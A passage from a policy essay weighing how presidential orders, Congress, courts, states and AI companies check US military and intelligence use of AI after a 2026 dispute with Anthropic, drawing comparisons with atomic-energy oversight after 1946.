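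The national security memorandum of 6 June directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and test it rigorously. It bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of US citizens. It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy, which would make it easier to drop another company that acted as Anthropic did.

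The order makes AI companies answer to the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and the memorandum makes suppliers answer to the agencies that buy from them. All of these agencies answer to the president. Klare describes no independent commission and no new duty to report to Congress, both of which the 1946 law provided. That law also put civilians in charge of a technology the army had developed, whereas the 2026 order gives a military intelligence agency a central role in reviewing models that civilians developed.

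The surveillance ban adds little protection, because it covers only surveillance that was already unlawful and the executive can authorise much of the rest. It would not clearly stop the government from recording and analysing everything people say in public, which Amodei thinks current law permits. It could still give officials a rule to cite if they wanted to refuse an order.

A president can also cancel either directive at any time. Trump scrapped President Biden's requirement that AI companies share the results of their safety tests with the government, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The government also has limited means of checking the models. Its civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million a year. Axios cites an outside estimate that the center would need $84 million to carry out its tasks under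 Trump's AI Action Plan.

In September 2026 Trump said that the country needed only a smart president to rein in AI, according to a *New York Times* report that Rendall and colleagues cite. The claim has some merit. A president can act within hours, as the June order against Anthropic's models showed, and Truman's personal reluctance probably did more than any law to keep the bomb out of use. But Americans cannot be sure of electing such a president every time. James Madison warned in 1787 that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm," and he argued for a constitution that would not depend on them.

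### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI safety by the summer of 2026, Axios reported, despite years of effort by members of both parties. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to have their most advanced models tested at the Energy Department before releasing them. That would restrain companies, but it would give the results to a department under the president.

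In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to write limits like Anthropic's into law, including a ban on the Pentagon's using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a law would answer the government's complaint about private companies setting the rules. But a president could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Congress overrode President Nixon's veto in 1973 to pass the War Powers Resolution, which was meant to limit wars Congress had not approved, but presidents have often found ways around it since.

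### What each check reached

| Check | What it stopped | What it delayed | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Army ownership of the atomic programme after 1946 | Military custody of bombs, by giving them to a civilian commission | The decision to use the bomb; so far, military uses of AI |
| Courts | The government-wide ban on Anthropic and the boycott by contractors | Nothing in the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude | The Pentagon's choice of supplier; secret uses that nobody can prove |
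| States | Nothing in federal use of AI | Nothing in federal use of AI | The armed forces and intelligence agencies |
| Companies | Anthropic's own consent to two military uses | Unrestricted military access to Claude, by several months | What the Pentagon does with a rival's model |

The courts performed best. Judge Lin suspended the sanctions within four weeks, which is quick for a court, and the government obeyed. But she could act only because Anthropic knew what the government had done and could show its losses. People under secret surveillance seldom have such knowledge or proof. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Foreigners living abroad would have an even harder time in an American court.

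States have regulated AI companies more readily than Congress has. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In July of that year the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those he considered burdensome. State laws can expose a company's failures, but they can't control how the armed forces use AI models.

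A company's refusal matters only if the government has no other supplier. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. That deal supposedly included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Having several suppliers is a strong check only when an unlawful operation needs all of them. If the government needs one of three, and each has the 20 per cent chance of complying assumed earlier, the chance that at least one complies is about 49 per cent.

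These checks worked, to the extent they did, while the technology still depended on many people. Engel became suspicious of the Manhattan Project because officials would not let him visit Oak Ridge, and other members of Congress heard rumours from constituents who worked at such sites. In 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior officers. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. According to April news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model, although Hegseth had declared the company a security risk the month before. The government's continued need for Anthropic's products gave the company some of its bargaining power. A government that owned a superintelligence able to build its own successors would not need a supplier's consent, and a judge might have no contract to examine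 or company to hear from.
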